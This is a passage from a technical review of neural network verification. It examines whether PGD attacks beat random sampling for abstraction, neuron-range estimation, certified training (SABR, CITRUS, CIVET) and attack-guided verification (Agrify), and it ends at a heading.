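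This result is better evidence for PGD than the ACAS Xu experiment, and it fits the expectation that gradients help more when a network has 784 inputs. But the input set also affects which neurons ARVerifier merges, so the faster runs could come from better merges, better stopping or both. The result also doesn't test CLEVEREST-NN's repeated attacks on abstract networks.

The same paper compares ARVerifier with NARv, the tool by Liu and colleagues, which uses random inputs. Both ran with VeriNet:

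| Networks | Radius | ARVerifier (PGD inputs) | NARv (random inputs) | VeriNet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | varies | 186 solved, 10.8 s | 186 solved, 9.8 s | 186 solved, 6.2 s |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 0.05 | 25 solved, 5.7 s | 25 solved, 3.5 s | 25 solved, 1.5 s |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 0.05 | 16 solved, 896 s | 13 solved, 1,108 s | 11 solved, 1,024 s |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 0.05 | 15 solved, 845 s | 12 solved, 987 s | 10 solved, 1,094 s |

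The times are averages per query. ARVerifier was faster than NARv on the deeper networks and slightly slower on the small ones. The paper attributes NARv's weaker first abstractions to its random inputs, but the tools also use different rules for merging and refining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the inputs. The reported improvement of 26.64% over NARv is the difference in total time divided by ARVerifier's time. Relative to NARv's time, the reduction is 21%, from 65,152 seconds to 51,445.

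On ACAS Xu, merging neurons saved time with Marabou but not with the faster verifiers, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN. VeriNet solved all 186 safety queries without abstraction, and each of the three abstraction tools tested made it slower; with CEGAR-NN, its average rose to 83.8 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 7.9 seconds per query on its own and 9.5 with ARVerifier. With abstraction, Marabou solved 183 queries instead of 180, and its average time fell from 147 seconds to 126. α,β-CROWN relies on branch and bound, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe as the state of the art in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*.

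Changing the abstraction itself has sometimes helped much more than the choice of inputs is likely to. On the robustness queries at a radius of 0.04, NARv solved 886 of 900 in an average of 169 seconds, while CEGAR-NN with sampled inputs solved 327 in an average of 2,742 seconds. Both tools used Marabou and the same stopping rule, so NARv's advantage comes from its other changes, such as the smaller initial split and the freezing of neurons. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2023) also extends CEGAR-NN and reports a significant improvement on several benchmarks.

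NARv without PGD also helped Marabou on larger networks. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, it raised the number of queries solved at a radius of 0.05 from 7 to 20 out of 25. On a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, it solved 7 of 12 queries at a radius of 0.003, while Marabou alone solved none in ten hours per query. On the easiest MNIST queries, at a radius of 0.02, it took 100 seconds on average, compared with 60 for Marabou alone.

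## Do gradient steps estimate neuron ranges better than random samples?

A verifier can also use sample inputs to decide how tightly to enclose each neuron, without changing the network. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient steps with random sampling for this purpose on 16 networks, and gradient steps did better on every one. But it used a single step in each direction, not the repeated steps of PGD, and it is unclear why gradient steps did better.

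### Two lines around a curve

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped activation that rises from 0 to 1. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier fixes it as on or off, but a sigmoid is curved everywhere, so verifiers enclose it between two straight lines. The lines only have to bound the curve over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. They can stay close to it when that range is short, because the curve is then almost straight, but not when the range is long.

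Finding a neuron's true range is at least as hard as the original verification problem, so verifiers compute a range that is guaranteed to contain it. Loose lines in one layer widen the computed ranges in the next, which makes the lines there looser too. In Wu and colleagues' example, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, the computed ranges are exact in the first hidden layer, 15% and 21% too wide in the second, and 72% too wide at both outputs.

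Computed bounds can also be too wide for ReLU networks. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give an example of a small network whose output ranges from −33 to 18.9. Box propagation gives a range of −56 to 32, and linear bounds give −42 to 24.3.

### An outer range and an inner range

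DualApp, the tool by Wu and colleagues, uses two ranges for each neuron. The outer range is computed in the usual way and contains every value the neuron can take. The inner range runs from the lowest to the highest value the neuron takes on a few inputs, so it always lies inside the true range. DualApp uses the inner range to choose where a line should touch the curve. It then uses the outer range to check that the line is valid, so a poor inner range can make the line looser but can't make the proof wrong.

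Suppose a neuron has an outer range of [−2, 3] and an inner range of [−1, 2], which happens to be its true range. For the upper line, DualApp tries the tangent at the top of the inner range. The sigmoid at 2 is 0.881 and its slope is 0.105, so the line is

y = 0.881 + 0.105(x − 2).

For positive x, the sigmoid bends downward and the tangent lies above it. For negative x, the sigmoid bends upward, so the gap between the line and the curve is smallest at one end of the negative part of the interval. The line is already above the curve at 0, so DualApp only needs to check the left end. At −2 the line is at 0.461 and the sigmoid is at 0.119, so the line is a valid upper bound.

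If the top of the inner range were 0.5, the tangent there would equal 0.035 at x = −2, which is below the curve. DualApp would then use the line that meets the curve at the outer left end and is tangent to it at about x = 0.92. The lower line in this example needs the same kind of fallback, because the tangent at x = −1 rises above the curve before x = 3.

The formulas in the 2022 paper use the inner left end instead of the outer one for this upper fallback line. With an inner range of [−1, 0.5], they would allow the invalid tangent at 0.5. This is probably a misprint, because the formulas for the lower line use the outer end correctly. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (2023), the published version of the paper, includes a proof that the method is sound.

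Wu and colleagues prove that the tangent at the true upper end is tighter, over the whole true range, than a tangent at any point beyond it. The theorem doesn't cover tangents at points inside the range, and these can be tighter on average. Here are three valid upper lines for the example:

| Where the line touches the curve | Gap at −1 | Gap at 2 | Average gap from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the top of the outer range | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
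| 2, the top of the inner range | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.92, the fallback line | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A line's average height over a range is its height at the midpoint, so the average gap shrinks as the tangent point moves toward the midpoint. The tangent at 2 is exact at the top of the range, which may matter more for some properties. An accurate inner range therefore guarantees an improvement over the first line in the table, but not over the third.

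### Finding the inner range

The sampling version of DualApp runs the network on n random inputs from the allowed box and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron. The gradient version treats each neuron separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the neuron's value at the centre of the box.
2. Take one signed step of size a against the gradient and another along it, both from the centre, and clip the two new points to the box.
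3. Use the neuron's values at these two points as the ends of its inner range.

This is the fast gradient sign method, applied twice to every neuron. In the toy network, the ReLU for h₂ receives 3x₁ − 4x₂. Steps of 0.5 from the centre lead to (0, 1) and (1, 0), where this expression equals −4 and 3, so two evaluations give the exact range.

Each random input gives a value for every neuron, so sampling takes n runs of the network however many neurons it has. The gradient version needs one gradient and two runs for every neuron, although these stop at the neuron's own layer. For a network with 500 hidden neurons, that is 500 gradients and 1,000 partial runs, which is comparable to 1,000 random samples. A convolutional network with 12,000 neurons needs 12,000 gradients and 24,000 partial runs. Full PGD would take far longer, because ten restarts of ten steps in each direction would require 200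 gradients per neuron.

### What the comparison found

Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on eight fully connected and eight convolutional sigmoid networks, half of them trained on MNIST and half on FashionMNIST. They measured the certified lower bound, the largest radius for which a method proves a network robust at an input. Gradient steps gave a larger bound than sampling on all 16 networks.

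The 2022 paper also reports that gradient steps took longer. *A Tale of Two Approximations* corrects this, reporting that they were faster on simple fully connected networks and slower on complex convolutional ones, as the estimates of computation above suggest.

Wu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether sampling or gradient steps are more precise. They favour sampling in their list of contributions and at the start of the section that presents the two algorithms, but favour gradient steps elsewhere in the introduction and in the results. The published version resolves the contradiction in favour of gradient steps.

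The certified lower bound kept rising with more random samples, but the gains almost stopped at about 1,000. Wu and colleagues conclude that further samples can't improve the inner range. It is more likely that further samples widen the range very slowly. In the earlier calculation for a linear function of 784 inputs, even a million samples reached only slightly further than a thousand. The bound can therefore level off while the inner range is still far too narrow.

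The other experiment varied the gradient step from 0.05 to 1 times the radius ε of the box. The certified lower bound was largest at a step of about 0.45ε, even though this step gave a less accurate inner range than a full step in the first hidden layer, and probably in later layers too when the box was small. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives a linear function of the inputs, so a full step of ε finds its exact extremes, while a step of 0.45ε goes only 45% of the way to them.

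The table of upper lines suggests why gradient steps beat random samples. A narrower inner range moves the tangent point inward, which reduces the average gap as long as the line stays valid. Gradient steps may therefore have done better because their inner ranges had a more useful width, rather than because they were closer to the true ranges.

One could test this explanation by running DualApp with each sampled range stretched around its midpoint, so that the sampled ranges are as wide, on average, as those from the gradient steps. The bounds would remain valid because validity depends only on the outer range. If the gradient steps still gave better bounds, their advantage would come from better estimates of how far each individual neuron can move. Neither version of the paper reports this test.

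### The 71.22% improvement

The largest improvement in the 2022 paper, 71.22%, is that of the sampling version of DualApp over RobustVerifier, an older tool that also uses linear bounds. It therefore doesn't show whether gradients do better than samples. The test used an eight-layer convolutional network for FashionMNIST, and the certified lower bound rose from 0.082 to 0.141. On the same network, DualApp did 2.97% worse than NeWise, another tool for S-shaped activations. NeWise is provably the tightest for monotonic networks, such as those with only non-negative weights, and Wu and colleagues suggest this as the reason.

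That experiment covered 17 sigmoid networks, with 100 images per network and 1,000 random samples per image. DualApp had a larger average bound than all four competing tools on 16 of the networks. The gains were usually small, with a median improvement of 2.1% over the best competing tool on each network. DualApp also took about 3 to 40 times as long as the other tools. The published version no longer includes the FashionMNIST network that produced the 71.22% figure, and it reports a maximum improvement of 66.53% and an average of 10.64%.

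### Learning where a line should touch

Sampling can also help to choose the lines before the verifier has seen any network. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, developed such a method for newer activation functions, such as Swish and GELU, for which nobody had worked out good lines by hand. To build the upper lines, their program first divides the possible ranges [l, u] into small groups. For some groups, it simply joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line. For the rest, it learns where a tangent should touch:

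1. Pick a range [l, u] and sample points on the activation curve within it.
2. Find the line with the smallest area beneath it that stays on or above all the sampled points, and record where a tangent close to this line touches the curve.
3. Repeat this for many ranges, then train a linear model or a small neural network to predict the tangent point from l and u.

Some of the resulting lines may cut through the curve between the sampled points, so the program uses a global optimiser to bound the largest violation in each group and raises all of the group's lines by that bound. The final lines are therefore valid even if the examples were poor.

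Paulsen and Wang added these lines to AutoLiRPA, an established tool for computing linear bounds, and tested it on about 100 images per network. On an MNIST network, the share of images proved robust rose from 34% to 74% with Swish activations and from 1% to 70% with GELU. On a CIFAR-10 network with Swish, it rose from 3% to 35%. Much of this gain may come from treating each activation function as a whole, because AutoLiRPA normally breaks it into simpler operations and bounds each one separately. A companion method, *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022), also starts with lines that are usually valid, then checks them with a solver and adjusts them if necessary.

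The examples in this method are ranges and points on a curve, not network inputs, so PGD does not apply to them. The learned rule gives the same line to any two neurons that share an activation function and outer range. DualApp's inner range adds information about the particular network and input region, which could in principle improve the learned rule too.

### Sampled ranges in place of proven ones

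Marzari and colleagues go further than DualApp by replacing the outer range with a sampled one. Their tool, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on uniform random inputs and puts each neuron's lowest and highest sampled values directly into the formulas for linear bounds. This makes the bounds much tighter, but they are no longer certain to hold.

In the toy network, underestimating a neuron's range can lead a verifier to accept a false property. The ReLU for h₂ receives values from −4 to 3, but a small sample might produce only values from −2 to 2. The upper line would then be h₂ ≤ (z + 2)/2, where z = 3x₁ − 4x₂. This line reaches at most 2.5 in the box, so a verifier would accept the property "h₂ is below 2.6", although h₂ is 3 at (1, 0).

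PT-LiRPA offers a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. To be confident, with probability ψ, that a sampled range holds for at least a share R of the input region, Marzari and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R)

random inputs. With both ψ and R at 99%, this gives 459. That is the right number for one end of the range, but the standard result for both ends together is 662. The requirement grows quickly if the guarantee has to cover a whole network. For 500 neurons, their formula asks for about 541,000 inputs per neuron at the same two levels.

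A range that holds for almost all of the region can still be far too narrow. For a linear neuron with 784 equally weighted inputs, the range from 1,000 random samples would typically cover 99.8% of the box by volume, but extend only about 7% of the way from the centre to the extremes. Attacks search for the inputs that such a range leaves out. Marzari and colleagues address this with two theorems based on extreme value theory, which uses the largest observed values to estimate how far the true extreme may lie beyond them. They also argue that treating a single isolated violation like a large unsafe region can be too conservative.

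They report certified radii up to 3.31 and 2.26 times those of two earlier probabilistic methods, and up to 3.62 times those of verifiers that give full proofs, at a confidence of at least 99%. The last figure compares a probabilistic guarantee with a full proof, so it doesn't show that the sampled ranges make a better verifier. Gradient steps would find wider ranges than random inputs, but the sample-size formula would no longer apply, because it assumes uniform, independent draws.

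### Finding neurons whose sign can change

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its computed range includes both positive and negative values, so the verifier can't determine whether the neuron is on or off. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases to solve, so fixing the sign of ten more neurons would cut the worst-case number of cases by a factor of 1,024. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), exact solvers usually can't find accurate bounds when hundreds of neurons are unstable.

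Sample inputs can prove that a neuron's sign changes. If the neuron receives a positive value on one input and a negative value on another, no tighter calculation can show that its sign is constant. In the toy network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) prove that h₂ changes sign. Samples can't prove that a neuron's sign is constant, because a neuron that is positive on every sample may be negative somewhere else. PT-LiRPA nevertheless treats such a neuron as always on, and so stops counting it as unstable without proof.

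A sound verifier could use the samples to decide when to tighten a neuron's range and when to split the neuron. If a neuron has an outer range of [−0.3, 5] but is positive on every sample, a tighter lower bound may prove that it is always positive. If the neuron is positive on some samples and negative on others, a tighter range can still improve the linear bounds on the ReLU, but only a split can make the ReLU linear.

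In networks with many inputs, gradient steps should be much better than random samples at finding both positive and negative values of a neuron. For a linear neuron with 784 equally weighted inputs, a thousand random samples will usually include both signs only if zero is near the middle of the neuron's range, within about 7% of the distance from the middle to either end. For the same neuron, a full gradient step in each direction finds both signs whenever both are possible. First-layer neurons don't need this test because box propagation already gives their exact ranges, but many neurons in later layers are nearly linear when the box is small. A step of ε would be better here than DualApp's 0.45ε because the aim is to reach the ends of the range.

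Recent verifiers have other ways to choose which neurons need more work. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in recent competitions combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, so they already have rules for choosing which neuron to split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses these rules to select a small set of neurons, then computes tighter bounds on several of them jointly. The rules select neurons with loose bounds, but a verifier can't tell from loose bounds alone whether a neuron's sign can still be fixed. Two gradient steps per neuron could sometimes show that it can't, before the verifier spends time on tighter bounds.

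## Does it matter where the box is placed when a network is trained to be verifiable?

Placement matters a great deal when the box is small. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) trained the same image classifier with small boxes placed by PGD and with small boxes placed at random. A verifier could then prove 61.0% of the test images robust with PGD placement, but only 28.3% with random placement. The chosen inputs shape the network during training, so this comparison doesn't test whether they would help a verifier with a network that is already fixed.

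### Training with box propagation

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on its training images. For an image of class t, the usual cross-entropy loss is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i and each y is a score. To make the network robust, one would like to lower the largest loss anywhere in the box of radius ε around the image, but computing that maximum exactly takes too long. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by PGD, which can't exceed the true maximum. Certified training uses box propagation to compute an upper bound uᵢ on each difference yᵢ − yₜ over the whole box, and lowers

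L = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)).

This loss is never below the true maximum, so a low value guarantees that every input in the box has a low loss.

Researchers evaluate the trained network by its standard accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy, which is the share it classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at radius ε. A timeout counts as a failure, so certified accuracy can understate how robust a network is.

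*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained networks with many methods under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 88.7%, and 72.4% of the images withstood attack. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the table lists certified accuracy as roughly zero. Training with box propagation over the whole region raised certified accuracy to 56.0% but lowered standard accuracy to 67.5%.

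Standard accuracy falls because the bounds are loose. A linear layer multiplies the radius of a box by the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron, and these factors compound from layer to layer. Training can reduce the loss only by keeping the weights small and switching neurons off, even where the true worst case is harmless. In CIFAR-10 networks that Müller and colleagues examined, box propagation left 65.5% of the ReLUs unstable after adversarial training, but only 1.2% after whole-box training. The network trained on whole boxes is much easier to verify but has less freedom to fit the data.

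### How SABR places a smaller box

Müller and colleagues propagate only part of the region. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), computes the loss for each training image x as follows:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD in the full box to find a point x* with a high loss.
3. Move x* inward, so that the small box will fit inside the full one: x′ = clip(x*, x − (ε − τ), x + (ε − τ)).
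4. Propagate the box of radius τ around x′ to get the upper bounds uᵢ.
5. Train on ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)) with these bounds.

If PGD ends at a corner of the full box, that point is also a corner of the small box after its centre is moved inward. With λ = 1 the method is whole-box training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

For the toy network, let class 1 be correct, so that the loss depends on z₂ − z₁, and let the region be the whole unit square, with centre (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.5. With λ = 0.2, τ is 0.1. Near the centre only x₁ affects z₂ − z₁, so PGD started there moves to (0, 0.5), which is one of the worst points in the square. The third step moves this point to (0.1, 0.5), and the small box covers x₁ from 0 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. Box propagation bounds z₁ between 3.4 and 6.4 and z₂ between 2.4 and 4.2, so z₂ − z₁ is at most 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8.

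| Inputs covered | Upper bound on z₂ − z₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 11 | 11.00 |
| Small box placed by PGD | 0.8 | 1.17 |
| Small box at the centre | −1.4 | 0.22 |
| True worst case in the square | −1 | 0.31 |

The whole-square loss is 35 times the true maximum. The PGD-placed box gives a much closer estimate, though it is still too high. The central box leaves out the worst inputs, so its estimate is too low.

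The SABR loss can also be too low, because PGD may miss the worst point and the small box may not contain it. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove anything about the full region. After training, Müller and colleagues use the complete verifier MN-BaB to check the full region around every test image, so a badly placed box in training can't make a proof wrong.

"Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need" also measures how closely the SABR loss approximates the true worst-case loss. For 100 images on a small MNIST network with a radius of 0.1, it compares the exact worst margin with estimates from SABR, whole-box propagation and PGD. SABR's estimates are the closest on average, even though SABR uses only 8 steps and PGD uses 50 with several restarts.

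Shrinking the box by the ratio λ reduces the excess error more than proportionally. If a box is very small, a ReLU leaves its radius unchanged when the neuron is on and reduces it to zero when the neuron is off. In a large box, nearly every ReLU is unstable and passes on about half the radius. Trained networks have more neurons off than on, so small boxes grow less, relative to their size, than large ones. But training with too small a box leaves the network hard to verify. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ from 1 towards 0.0125, certified accuracy under MN-BaB rose and then fell.

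### PGD, one gradient step, random centres and the original image

The comparison of placements used CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, with λ fixed at 0.05. Both accuracies are for the first 1,000 test images.

| Centre of the small box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, moved inward (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD, not moved inward | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| One gradient step | 80.8% | 58.2% |
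| Uniformly random | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

Compared with PGD, random centres raised standard accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and lowered certified accuracy by 32.7 points, a relative fall of 54%. Using the original image as the centre raised standard accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered certified accuracy by 33.6 points, a relative fall of 55%. The paper's text gives the percentage-point changes with percent signs, and two of its figures differ slightly from the table. It gives the gain in standard accuracy for random centres as 3.5 points, where the table implies 3.7, and the loss in certified accuracy for the single gradient step as 3.2 points, where the table implies 2.8.

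The earlier linear calculation explains why random centres did hardly better than the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. For a linear function with equal weights, moving the centre to a random position typically changes the output by about 1% of the largest possible change. The box around that centre adds another 5%, because λ is 0.05. A PGD-placed box reaches 100%. Training with the original image as the centre is the same as whole-box training at a twentieth of the radius, and in so many dimensions random placement is nearly the same too. Choosing new random centres in each round of training doesn't help much, because almost all of them are equally far from the worst case.

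One gradient step recovered 91% of the certified accuracy that PGD gained over random centres. Mao and colleagues suggest why weak attacks do well here. In their MNIST experiments, fewer neurons switched on or off across inputs sampled from a box when networks had certified training than when they had adversarial training. The loss is then closer to linear across the box, so a single gradient better predicts where the loss is highest.

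Moving the box inward made no clear difference. Certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher without this step, a difference of nine images out of 1,000. Tighter bounds didn't help either. Replacing box propagation with CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds, lowered certified accuracy to 56.7%. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a harder optimisation problem.

A well-tuned method would lose less by giving up the attack than the 33-point gap suggests. The small ratio λ = 0.05 suits PGD placement, but random placement would probably need a larger box. At λ = 1 every placement gives the same box, so random placement with a tuned λ could do at least as well as whole-box training. In tests by Mao and colleagues, whole-box training reached a certified accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 63.6% for SABR, so PGD's advantage would be at most about 8 points. The attack would still matter for standard accuracy,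 which was 77.9% with SABR and 67.5% with whole-box training.

Certified accuracy also can't show what went wrong with the random centres. The resulting network may have had many more real counterexamples, or it may have been robust on many images but too hard to verify. The table doesn't include accuracy under attack, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### One perturbation for many images

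The best place for a box depends on the threat. SABR assumes that an attacker can compute a separate perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a weaker threat because the attacker adds the same change to every image, for example with a sticker on a camera lens. Suppose each of two images has a perturbation that fools the network, but no perturbation works on both. Separate perturbations can then fool the network on both images, while a universal perturbation can fool it on only one.

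Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapt the placement of SABR's boxes to this case. Their method, CITRUS, works on a batch of images:

1. Use an attack to find a perturbation vⱼ for each image xⱼ.
2. Add each perturbation to every other image in the batch, and draw a box of radius τ around each result, xᵢ + vⱼ with i ≠ j.
3. Propagate all of these boxes and add up their losses.

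CITRUS never gives an image a box at that image's own perturbation. Xu and Singh argue that a perturbation harmful to only one image matters little to a universal attacker, so training against it would constrain the network needlessly. They prove that the harmful perturbations of the other images give an upper bound on the loss from perturbations that fool at least two images. The proof relies on the complete sets of these harmful perturbations, which would take too much computation to find. The small boxes only approximate those sets, so CITRUS, like SABR, needs a separate verifier after training.

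A test on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 supports leaving out an image's own box. When Xu and Singh added each image's own box, standard accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified universal accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%. Certified universal accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images, in groups of five, that the network still classifies correctly under the worst shared perturbation. The added boxes dominated the training loss, and the results were close to those of SABR.

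| Dataset and radius | SABR: standard | SABR: certified universal | CITRUS: standard | CITRUS: certified universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.4% | 83.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.4% | 41.6% | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.9% | 21.5% | 35.6% | 26.3% |

The extra boxes take time, since a batch of 5 images needs 20 of them and a batch of 10 needs 90. Xu and Singh found that larger batches tended to raise certified universal accuracy and lower standard accuracy. They did not test random perturbations in place of those from other images. A perturbation from another image may be nearly harmless to the image that receives it, so it is unclear how much CITRUS gains from the attack and how much from training with a weaker constraint.

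### A box inside the network

Certified training of variational autoencoders uses boxes without an attack. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns an input into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, called the latent space, and a decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw. Because the output is random, a guarantee has to hold with a stated probability. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, obtain one with a method called CIVET:

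1. Propagate the whole input box through the encoder, to bound the mean and standard deviation of each latent number.
2. Choose a latent box that contains at least a share 1 − δ of every Gaussian within those bounds.
3. Propagate the latent box through the decoder to bound the reconstruction error.

For instance, suppose there is one latent number, with a mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of at most 1. With δ = 0.05, the box must extend about 1.87 beyond each end of the range of means, so it runs from −1.97 to 1.97. A random draw falls outside it at most 5% of the time, whatever input the attacker chooses, so the bound on the decoder's error holds with probability at least 95%.

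The guarantee requires a box that covers enough probability. An attack could find a latent value with a large error, but a small box around it might cover almost none of the probability. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the box's position from the bounds. They combine three nested boxes, for δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, with weights of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the certified mean squared error was 0.0153, compared with 0.0760 after adversarial training, but the error without an attack was higher, at 0.0062 compared with 0.0043. Using only the largest box gave a certified error of 0.0219, so the choice of boxes affected the result here too. The paper also tests CIVET combined with SABR, but the main method needs no attack.

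### Are attack-placed boxes still competitive?

SABR's advantage over whole-box training depends on the radius. In tests by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SABR's certified accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher at a radius of 2/255, but less than 0.1 points higher at 8/255. Müller and colleagues set λ to 0.7 at the larger radius, and a box of that size can't be moved far within the whole box.

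The most thorough recent comparison is by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They searched automatically for the best trade-offs between certified and standard accuracy, with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark, and verified the selected networks with α,β-CROWN. The table gives certified accuracy, with standard accuracy in brackets. Where they list two networks for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

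| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-box | 56.0% (69.2%) | 35.4% (51.0%) | 21.6% (32.1%) |
| SABR | 64.4% (80.2%) | 35.0% (54.9%) | 28.9% (40.6%) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.5% (79.9%) | 35.3% (54.2%) | 30.7% (39.8%) |

MTL-IBP's loss is a weighted average of the loss at a PGD point and the whole-box loss, so it doesn't place a small box. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is generally the better choice for high standard accuracy at small radii, and MTL-IBP for the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods have similar results. For SABR, the ratio λ and the attack settings were among the choices that most affected the results. The search tuned every method on the test images, which is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were worse, so the figures in the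 table are somewhat optimistic.

Better tuning also changes how SABR compares with later methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also from 2026, combines the whole-box loss with a second loss that trains the network, on attacked images, to match the predictions of an adversarially trained one. It reports 28.2% certified and 40.1% standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, far above the older SABR figures it uses for comparison, 21.0% and 30.6%. The retuned SABR network is slightly ahead of the newer method on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer method still leads by 0.6 points in certified accuracy. The two studies tuned their methods differently, so gaps this small may not mean much.

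The retuned SABR network also weakens the case for CITRUS on TinyImageNet. If an image is proven safe against every perturbation in the box, it is also safe against any perturbation shared across images, so SABR's certified accuracy of 28.9% is a lower bound on its universal accuracy. That exceeds the 26.3% for CITRUS, and SABR's standard accuracy is also 5 points higher. CITRUS might improve with similar tuning.

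Boxes placed by an attack are therefore still competitive at small radii. But neither benchmark repeated the test with random centres, so the evidence on the effect of placement comes from only one dataset, one radius and one value of λ.

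## Can an attack shrink or divide the region that a verifier must search?

An attack can safely shrink the region when the task is to find the nearest adversarial example. It can also suggest where to divide the region, but none of the experiments below tests whether attack points work better than random points for this. The clearest measured gains came from computed bounds.

A verifier can set part of the region aside only with a proof that this part can't change the answer. A training method such as SABR can ignore most of the region without such a proof, because a separate verifier checks the trained network later.

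### Using the distance of a known adversarial example

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe Agrify, a tool that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. It treats each image as follows:

1. Run PGD to find an adversarial example, and record its distance r from the image, measured as the largest change to any input.
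2. Compute bounds for every neuron over the box of radius r.
3. Write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.
4. Ask an exact solver, Gurobi, for the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation. If the program has no solution, report that the network is robust.

The radius affects how many whole-number variables the program needs. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u and can have either sign, its output y satisfies

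y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. If the bounds show that the ReLU is always on or always off, the program can use y = z or y = 0 without the binary variable a, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

In an example from the paper, the weights imply that the three hidden neurons receive values within −5 ± 4r, 7 ± 5r and 1 ± 2r. PGD finds an adversarial example at r = 1, where only the third neuron's input can have either sign, so the program needs one binary variable instead of the three it would need at r = 2.

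Random sampling could also supply r, but the value would usually be larger. By the earlier linear calculation, for a network with 784 inputs, finding an adversarial example with 1,000 uniform samples would require a box about 15 times as wide as the smallest one that contains such an example. With five inputs, the box would need to be only about 1.3 times as wide.

### When the smaller box is safe

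An adversarial example at distance r proves that the nearest one is no farther away than r. A search for the nearest one can therefore ignore everything beyond r, as long as the solver also keeps the inputs within r, because the neuron bounds hold only there. Zhu and colleagues claim that their method is complete, but whether it is depends on how r compares with the query's own radius, ε:

- If r is at most ε, PGD has already shown that the query is SAT. The solver can only find a closer example.
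- If r is larger than ε, the query is still open. Bounds for radius r are valid but looser than necessary, so the verifier should use ε instead.
- If PGD finds no adversarial example, there is no r. The printed algorithm has no step for this case, but using ε would be safe.

A verifier cannot safely shrink its search box to the distance reached by a failed attack, because PGD can miss violations. Suppose the query's box has radius ε = 0.1, and a neuron's input ranges over 1 ± 15r in a box of radius r. If the verifier used r = 0.05, the input would range from 0.25 to 1.75, and the verifier would treat the neuron as always on. In the full box the input ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron can switch off, and the verifier could miss a real counterexample.

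Agrify's default target could also cause errors, because it looks only for inputs that the network assigns to the runner-up class. If the network assigns PGD's example to a third class, the nearest runner-up example may lie beyond r. The solver would then find nothing, and the printed algorithm would report that the network is robust although PGD had found a counterexample.

The paper's worked example also minimises the sum of the changes, while r measures the largest change. Suppose PGD changes two inputs by 1 each, and another adversarial example changes one input by 1.5. The second example has the smaller sum but lies outside the box of radius 1. Both problems are easy to fix by allowing any wrong class and minimising the largest change.

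### Where Agrify's speed-up came from

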